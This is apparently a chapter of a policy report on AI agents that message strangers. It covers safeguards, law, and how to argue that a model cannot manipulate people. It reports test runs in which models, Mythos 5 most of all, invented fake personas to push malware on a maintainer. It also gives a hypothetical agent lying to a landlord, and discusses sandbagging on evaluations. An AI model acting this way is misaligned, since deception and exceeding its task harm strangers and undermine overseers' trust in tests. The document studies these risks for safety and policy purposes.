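Mythos 5 is clearly the worst of the eight models, but others also created fake identities, so neither the prompt error nor one unlucky run can account for the behaviour. Opus 4.8 created one in 27% of its runs but tried to influence a human reviewer in only 6%, perhaps because it often ran out of space before it got that far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also found fake identities among that model's attack activities. That result is harder to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

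The rates depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's reconstruction of a challenge with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. In the other laboratory's test, the rate for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 was 1% or less, a wide gap even though the two laboratories counted somewhat different things.

### Willing but unsuccessful

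The attack on myNetwork failed because Demir happened to read the code and the maintainer took his warning seriously. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The outcome is therefore weak evidence that Mythos 5 can't persuade a maintainer to accept harmful code. It made one serious attempt, against an alert opponent with time to spare, and still made him doubt himself. Without Demir's warning, a tired volunteer might have accepted a working bug fix that a second user had praised.

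Getting the malware accepted would not prove great persuasive skill, because maintainers accept changes from strangers every day and most of the danger lay in hiding the malware well. The agent also showed poor judgement, since the maintainer's software had no connection with the range and getting the change accepted would not have produced the flag. However, it ran two personas in one discussion without help, which was more independent than Anthropic's earlier tests of Mythos Preview would have suggested, although two accounts in a single thread are much easier to manage than a network.

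The incident is much better evidence about willingness than about ability. Nobody told the agent to invent people, and it did so for a test score. The simulated challenges show why willingness and ability need to be measured separately, which matters for any safety argument based on what a model can't do. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had a rate of zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw practical obstacles, so a more capable successor with the same inclinations might go ahead. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside its task, which is more reassuring if it would reason the same way outside a test.

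XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both find that Anthropic's newer models behave better than Mythos 5, but differ mainly on why. In its study of the earlier incidents, Anthropic attributed a similar improvement to changes in training, and found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. AISI is not confident that better training explains the improvement, because the newer models are also much more likely to recognise a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs on the simulated challenges. Both explanations could be partly right, and tests that the models recognise as tests can't distinguish between them.

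A review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents, may help. AISI is giving it the transcripts of the July runs. METR also has a separate agreement with Anthropic to investigate the company's own four incidents, with access to Anthropic's staff and confidential information. METR has not yet published its findings on the AISI runs, so the only detailed analyses so far come from the institute that ran the test and the company that made the model.

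## Limits on what agents may send: permissions, platform rules and law

In AISI's simulations, an explicit prohibition in the agent's notes did not always stop it from attacking. Limits on the tool that sends messages don't depend on the model following instructions, because the harness can block a message. Users and operators can choose from about six such limits, and platforms and legislators have added their own rules.

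### From no sending to free sending

| Limit | What it prevents | What it costs the user | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sending | All contact with outsiders | The user writes and sends everything | A browser logged in to webmail restores the ability |
| Drafts only | Messages the user never saw | A visit to the mailbox for each message | The user sends drafts unread |
| Approval of each message | Surprise messages | Interruptions; work stops overnight | Clicking becomes a habit |
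| Approved recipients only | Messages to strangers and invented addresses | No new contacts | People on the list have no protection |
| Cap on volume | Mass mailings and runaway loops | Slow progress on large jobs | One harmful message fits under any cap |
| Free sending with a log | Nothing in advance, but the log helps to trace a message | Almost nothing | Nobody reads the log in time |

The table is ordered from the tightest control over the agent to the loosest, which doesn't quite match how safe each arrangement is for strangers. Strangers can still get messages from an agent whose user approves every message, but not from one that may write freely to only three colleagues.

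Nylas, which sells email software to developers, considers a list of approved domains the most effective of these limits. In its *Restrict AI agent email recipients*, the harness refuses any address outside the list, so a message to an invented address is never sent. Nylas says most agents in commercial use need only one or two domains, their own company's and the customer's. That is plausible for customer service, but the homeowner's agent has to write to roofers it finds during the task, whose domains can't be listed in advance.

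The same guide adds a volume cap to stop an agent stuck in a loop. A cap on each agent does little to limit total volume on a platform with thousands of them. If each of the 27,000 agents on iLands had sent one email a day, no sensible per-agent cap would have stopped any of them. A cap per recipient would have done more to protect Jeff Sebo, who received about 40 of their emails in a week.

Requiring a person to approve each message an agent sends becomes a weaker safeguard as the requests accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming tool approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work with the tool and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5%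 after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automatic check the default, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. They were also judging commands rather than messages, and most people will read an email to their landlord more closely than a line of code. But someone approving an agent's fiftieth follow-up to a supplier probably reads it about as closely as the testers read the commands.

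### Defaults in late 2026

Several products request approval before sending messages. Mistral's agent stops for approval before it sends or posts anything, according to the company's *Safety and approvals*. OpenAI lets companies build agents that run on a schedule or answer in a team's chat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* lists "Always ask" as the default for actions that change something, but an agent's builder may be able to choose "Never ask". The builder can also restrict email to a single domain.

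Google's personal agent, Gemini Spark, is designed to ask before it sends communications or submits web forms. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* warns that Spark's safeguards are not guaranteed to work, and that users who are offline may be unable to stop a scheduled task. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* says only that the phone assistant "aims" to ask before actions such as messaging a driver. Google does not offer Spark in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

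Claude has moved furthest towards sending without asking. Its Gmail connection could not send email until August 2026, as 9to5Google's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* noted. At first, users had to approve each message by default, and Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* explained in September how to turn that off. In late October Anthropic began making Auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, Claude can send emails without asking unless an automated check flags them or the user's organisation requires approval, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. Anthropic warns that the check "can miss risky actions". Users can switch back to approving each message.

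The browser version of Claude offers the same choice, plus a mode with no checks. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* advises users to stay close when the work involves "messages sent as you". It also forbids Claude to create accounts in any mode, which is one of the few product limits that protect outsiders more than the user. The rule applies only to that product, so it did not prevent Mythos 5 from setting up fake accounts in AISI's test.

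OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a setting that allows low-risk actions, while higher-risk ones may need confirmation or fail, unless another policy overrides it. OpenAI lists sending an email among the actions that may need extra review. Some individual apps offer "Allow all actions", but the standard account-wide menu does not.

OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun, has the loosest limits. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an agent with the messaging tool can by default write across conversations and messaging services. On most channels, an unknown person who writes to the agent gets a pairing code instead of an answer. These defaults protect the operator but not strangers the agent writes to.

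Automatic checks have a similar bias. Anthropic built the check in its programming tool to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Its examples are leaked data, deleted work and excessive access rights. Sending an email is irreversible, but Anthropic's published tests don't include an email that misleads the recipient without harming the user, so it is unknown how often the check would block one.

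### A lie the user is glad to approve

Suppose a tenant asks an agent to get her a particular flat. The flat is advertised with a no-pets rule, and she has a dog. The agent writes to the landlord, falsely, that she has no animals and that another landlord's offer to her expires tonight. The approval card shows her the landlord's email address and the text, and she gladly clicks "Allow" because the email is better than anything she would have written. The landlord cancels two viewings and gives her the flat.

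None of the usual safeguards malfunctioned. The email went to the right person, leaked none of her data and did what she wanted. The landlord would have been on any list of approved recipients, one email is within any sending cap, and the log accurately recorded the false message. An agent limited to drafting could still have written the email for her to send herself.

Requiring the user's approval protects the user from the agent, but it doesn't protect the recipient. The landlord agreed to nothing, and the user who approves the message gains from deceiving him. The researchers' review of every comment in the Reddit experiment had the same weakness. A hijacked agent can also write from an address that the recipient trusts.

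Tenants lied to landlords long before there were agents, but an agent makes lying easier. It can write to 40 landlords in an evening with a different story for each, and it may add details the tenant would not have dared to invent. If she approves the emails, the landlords can at least hold her responsible, which is a real advantage over emails nobody read. But if she only skims them, she may not even know which claims about her are false. The landlords' only safeguard is that the model may refuse to write the emails.

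### What platforms demand

Platforms have more reason than users to consider recipients, because unwanted messages drive people away. GitHub forbids accounts registered by software, but allows "machine accounts" if a person sets them up, accepts the terms and takes responsibility for what they do. The terms therefore require a human to be responsible for an account like MJ Rathbun's, though a maintainer such as Scott Shambaugh may still not know who that person is.

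X forbids unsolicited automated replies and direct messages, and offers a label for automated accounts. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 emails a day to personal Gmail accounts to authenticate the emails, keep spam complaints low and let recipients unsubscribe from marketing with one click. An agent that sends ten well-researched pitches a day stays far below that threshold.

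A rule against undisclosed AI accounts works only if the platform finds them. Reddit's filters missed enough of the Zurich team's accounts for its experiment to run.

### What the law demands

| Rule | Applies since | Messages covered | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAN-SPAM Act (United States) | 1 January 2004 | Commercial email, including single messages | An honest sender line and subject, a postal address and a way to opt out |
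| California's bot disclosure law | 1 July 2019 | Bots that deceive Californians online to make a sale or influence a vote | Disclosure that the account is a bot |
| Telephone Consumer Protection Act (United States) | 1991; AI voices since a ruling of 8 February 2024 | Calls with an artificial or recorded voice | In general, no call without prior consent |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | 2 August 2026 | AI systems that interact directly with people | Notice at the first contact that it is an AI |

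The telephone rule is the strictest because it requires consent rather than disclosure. The Federal Communications Commission applied it to AI voices after thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls imitating President Biden. People who get an illegal call can sue for at least $500. But in 2025 the Supreme Court held that trial courts don't have to accept the commission's reading of the law.

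CAN-SPAM doesn't require senders to get the recipient's consent or mention AI, and recipients can't sue under it. It applies to the sales pitches from iLands' agents, but opting out of one seller's emails may not help much if every agent works for a different seller. It doesn't cover emails whose main purpose isn't commercial, such as a campaign's appeal to a voter or the thank-you note to Rob Pike. California's law wouldn't have covered the note either, because the agent wasn't trying to sell him anything or influence his vote.

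The European duty is the broadest. The law firm Cobalt notes that a 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed the rules for high-risk systems but kept the August date for Article 50. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* mentions one grace period, which gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, depending on the company.

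Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on this duty, providers must design an agent to disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting, wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. An AI label at the top of an email is one acceptable form of disclosure, but a line in the terms and conditions or a vague word such as "assistant" is not enough.

The guidelines exempt an AI text from this notice if a person has properly reviewed it and sent it as the recipient's main correspondent. The mere possibility of human review doesn't qualify, and a reflexive click on "Allow" presumably shouldn't either, but the landlord can't tell whether the user reviewed the text carefully. User approval can therefore remove the notice, which is the only information he would have received under the law.

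The exemptions leave other gaps. People who use an AI system for purely personal purposes don't have the duties of a professional user, though the provider still has to build in the notice. The rules cover open-source systems but not free components that aren't AI systems by themselves. If a hobbyist connects OpenClaw to a rented model, it is unclear whether the provider is the hobbyist, OpenClaw's developers or the model's supplier. Systems made solely for research are also exempt. That exemption might cover a covert study like the one on Reddit, though the usual rules on ethics and data protection would still apply.

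Article 50 also requires professional users to label AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Text is exempt only if its substance has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A spelling check isn't enough. Acutus, which published its articles after only a hasty check and did not name its owner, would have struggled to claim this exemption in Europe.

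### When no person chose to send the message

An agent can't be sued or fined, so responsibility falls on the people and companies that develop or use it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a refund, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since 1 January 2026 similarly prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

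The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else caused it. An operator who let an agent write to strangers without review will have difficulty arguing that the harm was unforeseeable, particularly after the publicity around MJ Rathbun. The model's developer has a better chance, because it didn't choose the accounts or the recipients.

Rules that depend on intent are harder to apply. California's bot law covers people who use a bot intending to mislead, and laws against false police reports generally require that the person knew the report was false. Nobody at Anthropic knew of the Philadelphia tip until ten weeks after the model submitted it. Negligence is a more promising basis for such cases because a court can ask whether the operator took reasonable care without deciding what the model intended. The first obstacle is often finding the operator. Shambaugh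 knew the agent's name within hours but still doesn't know whom he could sue.

### Whether an AI label weakens a message

The European rules rely largely on labels, and the evidence suggests that a plain AI label does little to reduce persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested a label that used the EU's design. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and by 13.1 points with it. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal, the effect fell to 6.3 points.

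One weakness of that result as a guide to agents' emails is that the label told people nothing new. Between 98 and 99% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew that they had talked to an AI. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, avoided this problem by telling some readers that a human expert had written the text. In their experiment, described earlier, the text shifted readers' views by almost 10 points. That shift was about one point smaller with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that chance could explain. Older readers reacted about three points more negatively to the AI label.

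Other studies do find a penalty, mostly in people's opinions of a message or its sender. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, includes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments in which disclosing the use of AI lowered people's trust in the sender. A message can apparently lower someone's opinion of its sender and still change their mind.

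*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people. Warning them that an AI tended to flatter its users made them trust it less, but had little effect on how far they followed its advice. A plain AI label didn't significantly change even their opinion of it.

The duty to name the person an agent acts for may not be enough either, because it could leave most of the agent's influence intact. Everyone in the transparency experiment knew that the chatbot was working for a campaign, and it still persuaded them. Senders can also lie in a statement of purpose.

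In these experiments, people had to read the message or talk to the chatbot. A busy recipient who sees "AI" at the top of an email can delete it unread, in which case the email has no influence. The label may be most useful for helping people decide what to skip, but that also gives senders a reason to leave it off.

### How strict the limits should be

The case for strict limits starts from the recipients, who suffer much of the harm from a bad message and have no say in the agent's settings. On this view, an agent should not write to strangers unless a person has read the message and the recipient knows that an agent sent it. Instructing the agent is a weak substitute for these limits. For example, Sage's order after the Christmas emails left the agents' accounts in place.

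The argument against these limits is that they remove the reason for having an agent. A homeowner who has to approve five enquiries to roofers, five answers about the roof and two reminders might as well write the messages. A list of approved recipients makes the task impossible, and an agent that can only write drafts does little more than a chatbot. Anthropic reports that business customers who use Auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though this may be because the keenest users switched to it first. The roofers would lose too, because most of them want the enquiry.

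Users of Anthropic's programming tool reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude puts to them. This suggests that asking people to approve a plan is a better check than asking them to approve each action, because they consider the plan more carefully. A homeowner could approve one plan that specifies which kinds of firm the agent may contact, what it may claim about the roof and how often it may write again. The harness can enforce the limit on the number of messages.

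This arrangement suits the roofer, whose interests mostly match the homeowner's. It doesn't help the landlord, because the tenant would approve a plan to conceal the dog as readily as she approved the email. Protecting him would require a check that compares the agent's claims with what the tenant told the agent, and blocks false ones even if she objects. The main products' permission settings don't offer such a check, and few customers would pay for an assistant that overruled them in a stranger's favour. Platforms or the law would probably have to require it.

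## What a claim that a model cannot manipulate people assumes

A developer would need few of these limits if its model could not manipulate anyone, whatever tools an operator gave it. Some AI companies test their models for this ability before release, and a model that scores low enough needs no special safeguards against manipulation. The roofer and the landlord don't know about the test, but their protection depends on how closely it resembles later use of the model.

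### Any realistic setting, or one particular set-up

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set a high bar for an inability argument. The developer has to show that the AI could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any setting it might realistically end up in, including an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. Applied to manipulation, their standard argument runs roughly like this:

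1. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, works out how a user or the model itself could cause the harm if nothing restricted the model.
2. The red team designs "proxy tasks", chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out those plans either.
3. The model fails the tasks, even after the developer has trained it on examples of how to do them.
4. The developer shows that this training would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
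5. The developer shows that the model won't gain the ability later, through learning or modification while it is in use.
6. The developer shows that its red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the model's users, and the model itself, will be.

Clymer and colleagues expect the last step to be difficult, because users connect models to other software, known as scaffolding, and no red team will find the best scaffolding for every task. The developer can argue that scaffolding won't improve enough to matter, or promise to watch for advances and reassess. For manipulation, a mailbox counts as scaffolding, and so does OpenClaw, which did not exist when they wrote their paper.

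A company might make a narrower claim, such as that its assistant can't manipulate outsiders because it only drafts text for its user. This can be true and useful to know, but it applies only to that deployment configuration. Clymer and colleagues would class it as a control argument, which relies on restrictions around the model as well as on what the model can do. The company then has to show that the restrictions hold, for instance that the assistant can't use a browser to get around them. It wouldn't need to show this if the model were incapable of manipulation in every realistic setting.

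The two claims also differ in what they count as harm. Clymer and colleagues wrote about catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A model that is incapable of causing harm on that scale could still talk a landlord into cancelling two viewings. When a company reports that its model is not dangerously manipulative, "dangerously" normally refers to harm on a very large scale.

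### Direct tests and missing abilities

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) adapts this framework to a model that manipulates employees of the company that built it, for example to escape its restrictions. Most of the paper's requirements for arguing that a model cannot manipulate people also make sense when those people are strangers.

In a direct test, the model tries to manipulate people in conditions close to its intended use, and the testers count how often it succeeds. Dassanayake and colleagues stress that realistic tests of this ability need human participants, unlike tests of most other dangerous abilities. Testers also have to make sure the model is trying, since most models learn in training to refuse such requests. They can use a version without that training, train the model to manipulate, or write prompts that get around its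 refusals.

Dassanayake and colleagues suggest, as an example of a passing result, 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Reaching that confidence takes many people, because a model with a true success rate of 0.1% would fail 4,603 times in a row slightly less than 1% of the time. The testers therefore need 4,603 attempts at each task without a single success, or about 6,600 if one attempt succeeds. Even the eight-week experiment with a covert chatbot had fewer participants than that.

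An indirect argument avoids some of this work by showing that the model lacks an ability that manipulation requires. Dassanayake and colleagues list three candidates: understanding its own situation, planning over many steps, and "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel. Each needs its own tests and pass mark. They consider this argument weaker because it also assumes that the list covers every way of manipulating someone. A model that reads people well but plans badly might still manipulate them in a short exchange.

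That exception covers much of what agents do to strangers. Emailing a roofer an invented competing quote takes little planning, as did claiming that Heifer had validated a benefits tool. Planning matters more for the attacks that worry Dassanayake and colleagues, in which a model spends months winning over a research team. A low planning score is therefore better evidence that the AI company is safe from manipulation than that the roofer is.

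They also want the pass marks to include a margin for later improvements from tools, further training or scaffolding, but they don't suggest how large it should be. Nobody can say in general how much email access adds to a model's ability to manipulate people, so any figure would be a guess until somebody tests the model with that access.

Both kinds of argument fail if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This is a particular problem for claims about manipulation, because deceiving testers about an ability is itself a form of manipulation. Testers can vary the context and the signs of monitoring to see whether the model suddenly does better. They can also add random noise to the model's internal numbers. A model that lacks an ability should get steadily worse as noise is added, while a sandbagging model may at first improve because the noise disrupts the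 sandbagging. Dassanayake and colleagues warn that such methods don't yet give complete assurance.

### One chance in a thousand, a thousand times

A success rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, and for a single conversation it is. But an agent can try again with someone else. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.1%:

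| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 300 | 26% | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 8,640 | 99.98% | 8.6 |

The last row is one day's output for an agent that sends six emails a minute. At that rate, a model that only just passed the test would manipulate eight or nine people a day on average, if strangers were as easy to manipulate as the test participants.

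By the same formula, keeping the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts below 1% requires a success rate per attempt of about 0.001%, or one in 100,000. To show that with 99% confidence, a developer would need roughly 460,000 attempts without a success. No company will recruit that many people for each task, so direct tests alone can't support a claim of inability for an agent that writes to thousands of strangers. The developer also has to limit how many attempts the agent can make, which turns the claim into a control argument.

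Clymer and colleagues also use 0.1% as an example, but theirs is the acceptable probability of a catastrophe over the whole period in which a company deploys its AI systems. Anyone comparing safety cases should check which of the two a figure refers to. If one successful manipulation were enough to cause the catastrophe, keeping the total risk within 0.1% over 1,000 attempts would require a success rate of one in a million per attempt.

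Whether a single success matters depends on the agent's goal. The agent in AISI's test needed only one maintainer to accept the malware. If one person pays a fake invoice, that person loses money, but it is not a disaster for society.

### When one attempt affects the next

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't affect the others. But an agent's messages usually share a model, a sender's address and a story. Suppose one story in ten fools 1% of recipients and the other nine fool nobody. The average success rate is still 0.1%. But if an agent picks one story at random and sends it to 1,000 people, the chance that it fools anyone is only about 10%, roughly the chance of picking the good story. If it does pick that story, it can expect ten victims. Sharing a story therefore makes a campaign less likely to fool anyone but increases the number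 of victims when it succeeds, which the average of one victim per campaign doesn't show.

Spam filters can end a whole campaign. If a mail service blocks the sender after 100 of 1,000 messages, the chance of at least one success drops from 63% to under 10%. Reddit's filters had a similar effect on most of the Zurich accounts.

Recipients can also warn each other, as Sinan Can Demir warned the maintainer about the malware. Warnings work best when the targets know each other or share a forum. If a tenant's agent tells forty landlords forty different stories, the landlords have no reason to check with each other.

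Other dependencies help the agent. It can switch from wording that got no answer to wording that got replies, which raises its success rate over time. If it persuades one member of a group, it can mention that person when it contacts the next.

The formula also assumes that an agent contacts people at random. If one person in 100 falls for a certain trick 10% of the time and everyone else never does, the average success rate is again 0.1%, and ten messages to random people have a 1% chance of at least one success. If the agent can recognise susceptible people and writes to ten of them, the chance is 65%. This may be the most serious weakness of a per-person success rate from a test, because test participants come to the researchers, whereas an agent with a web browser can look for its own targets. There is little evidence on how well agents can find susceptible people.

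### Many small changes of opinion

The effect of a campaign meant to move public opinion is roughly the number of people who get the message, times the share who read it, times the average change in opinion among those readers. "At least one success" is the wrong measure for such a campaign, because among a million readers somebody will change their mind about almost anything.

If an agent emails 200,000 voters, 5% of them read the message, and support for a proposal rises by 4 percentage points among those readers, the proposal gains 400 supporters (200,000 × 0.05 × 0.04). Four hundred votes can decide a council seat but would make no difference to most national elections. The 4-point rise has to be an average that includes readers whom the email annoyed into opposing the proposal, and it should be measured some time later, since opinions often drift back.

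A test designed to detect individual successes could miss this effect. Researchers who want an 80% chance of detecting a 4-percentage-point difference on an evenly split yes-or-no question need about 2,450 people in each of two groups. With smaller groups, they will often find "no significant effect" for a model that could swing the council seat if the campaign's 200,000 emails got past spam filters.

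### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks for which it sets formal thresholds (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current wording is in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for handling severe risks. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in certain high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions with the model", to a degree that would reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls the threshold exploratory and says research on manipulation is at an early stage.

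Whether the claim covers third parties depends on what counts as an interaction. A roofer who answers an agent's email is interacting with the model even if he thinks he is writing to a homeowner, since the wording doesn't require him to know. It is a stretch to say that someone who reads a post on an agent's blog without replying is interacting with the model. An employer who turns down an applicant because of such a post has had no contact with the model, and neither has the applicant.

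DeepMind's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), describes the threshold more narrowly, as concerning "direct human-AI interactions". On that reading, the threshold excludes public posts, and email is at best a borderline case. DeepMind could settle this by adding a few words on whether the threshold covers people a model reaches through messages or publications.

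Google DeepMind also classifies harmful manipulation as misuse, meaning harm that people cause with its models. Its separate rules on misalignment concern models that might undermine human control or speed up AI research. An agent that smears a volunteer on its own initiative doesn't fit well in either category. The framework is for severe harm, and one angry blog post would be far below its threshold however the company classified it. But the gap would matter if many agents did this without being told to.

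If a model reaches the framework's manipulation threshold, the company considers the scope of the deployment before an outside release, reasoning that a small private release may be much less risky than a public one. If the model stays below the threshold, the company treats the risk as acceptable without that step, because the model should lack the necessary abilities. This also favours a general claim over one tied to a configuration, since the test result then has to hold for every configuration that customers build later.

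To allow for this, DeepMind says it tries to test models with suitable scaffolding and other aids, so that the tests reflect the systems people are likely to build. It also monitors models after release. But a new version of a model triggers a full reassessment if it has a meaningful new capability or a material improvement in performance that could undermine the earlier justification. Giving an unchanged model a Gmail account is not obviously either of these, although the company could decide to treat it as a new capability.

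### A chatbot against flashcards

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied the threshold. The company recruited 610 people through Prolific. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them of a position and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Participants rated their opinion before and afterwards, and the researchers also measured whether they were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

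On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did. The company found no significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results were not close to the "alert threshold", which is set below the manipulation threshold to give early warning. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the manipulation threshold.

In this study, a conversation with the model was more manipulative than a stack of cards, but not dangerously so, for people who had agreed to take part and knew they were using a chatbot. The study did not test how the model would do when posing as someone such as Anna from Purchasing. It was also too small to rule out moderate effects. For a petition that about half the participants would sign, groups of 421 and 189 are likely to reveal only differences of 12 percentage points or more. Even if none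 of the 421 had given in to some all-or-nothing trick, we could conclude with 99% confidence only that its success rate was below about 1.1%. At a rate of 1.1%, 300 independent attempts would have a 96% chance of at least one success.

DeepMind separately measured how often the models used manipulative techniques. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than its predecessor, even when it was told only to help someone reach a decision. DeepMind saw no sign that this made the model more effective. It did not base its conclusion on this measure, because the threshold is about what people could achieve by misusing the model. For third parties, the frequency may matter just as much, since an agent that pressures people without being told to will do so to people nobody meant to manipulate.

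In March 2026 King reported a much larger programme of nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers told the model to manipulate people in simulated investment decisions and in choices between dietary supplements, among other subjects. The model was least effective on health. Success in one area did not predict success in another, which the company takes as support for testing each high-stakes area separately. If results don't carry over from investments to supplements within the same kind of chat, there is little reason to assume that they carry over from chat to email.

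King acknowledges that behaviour in a laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. She also says the subjects the company plans to study next include agentic capabilities, sound, video and images. So as of March, the tests did not cover how agentic capabilities affect manipulation, although other companies' agents had been writing to strangers for months.

### OpenAI and the European code

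OpenAI used to test its models' persuasiveness with old posts from r/ChangeMyView, without posting anything there. The models wrote replies to the posts, and human raters compared them with replies that people had written. By early 2025, its leading models ranked at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile of the human writers. This avoided experimenting on the forum's users, but the raters were judging how persuasive a text looked, not responding to a challenge to their own opinions. The test also left out the need to get the attention of a poster who could ignore the reply, and the option of winning that poster over with an invented life story, both of which applied to the Zurich accounts.

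In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to DeepMind's rules. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. This is defensible if the company doubts that tests of persuasive text predict much harm. OpenAI's framework also no longer depends on showing that a model cannot manipulate people. The reports on the Russian and Iranian campaigns came out of this new approach. Its main drawback for third parties is that disclosure can come too late, as it did for the schools in Peru, which had held their events months before OpenAI published anything.

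By contrast, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes harmful manipulation one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models always have to assess. The code is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its description of harmful manipulation covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, and mentions people who are unaware of the influence. That description fits the recipient of a disguised email much better than DeepMind's wording does.

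Under the code, developers assessing a model's risks should also consider what tools it can use and how much human oversight it has, and should test it with scaffolding and tools like those its users will have. They should update their report on the model if the report's justification no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained access to more tools. This suggests that connecting a model to a mailbox could reopen the question of whether it can manipulate people. But the duty to update the report is on the model's developer, who may not know that a customer has connected one.

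### The 2026 reports

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), the newest large report, devotes about 14 pages to harmful manipulation, compared with about three in the report on Gemini 3 Pro. Those pages include sections on how the testers brought out the model's abilities and on independent testing. The chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons but none on manipulation. Because the report doesn't present a dedicated filter as a second line of defence, the protection of someone who receives an agent's email depends more on the ability tests and the model's general training.

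xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes harmful manipulation among the dangerous abilities it assesses. Customers can run this model as a single agent or in a mode with several agents. A fake crowd needs more than one speaker, so a test of the single-agent mode would leave open whether the other mode could produce one. Anthropic's evaluation of Mythos Preview, described earlier, did look at whole influence campaigns.

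Some outside researchers measure willingness instead of ability. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, records how often models try to persuade someone when asked to. In August 2025, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and two Gemini models almost always tried to persuade on controversial subjects and conspiracy theories, and did so less often on clearly harmful topics. In the newer tests, GPT and Claude models had improved, while Gemini had got worse. A model that refuses to try protects strangers in any configuration in which it keeps refusing. But the claim that it will refuse is about its behaviour rather than its ability, and Clymer and colleagues would require a separate argument for it, which they call trustworthiness.

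### Changes that should reopen the claim

A developer that has tested a model in a chat window has evidence about that configuration. Each of the following changes removes something that the test took for granted:

| Change | What the earlier test took for granted | What to test now |
|---|---|---|
| A new outbound tool | People had chosen to open a chat | Whether people read and act on messages they never asked for |
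| An account of its own | People knew they were talking to a chatbot | How they react to the name and history the account displays |
| Memory between sessions | Every conversation started from nothing | Whether the agent has more success after weeks of contact |
| More recipients | A success rate per person was enough | The total effect, and whether the agent seeks out easy targets |
| Less approval | A person would see a message before it went out | What the agent sends when nobody is looking |

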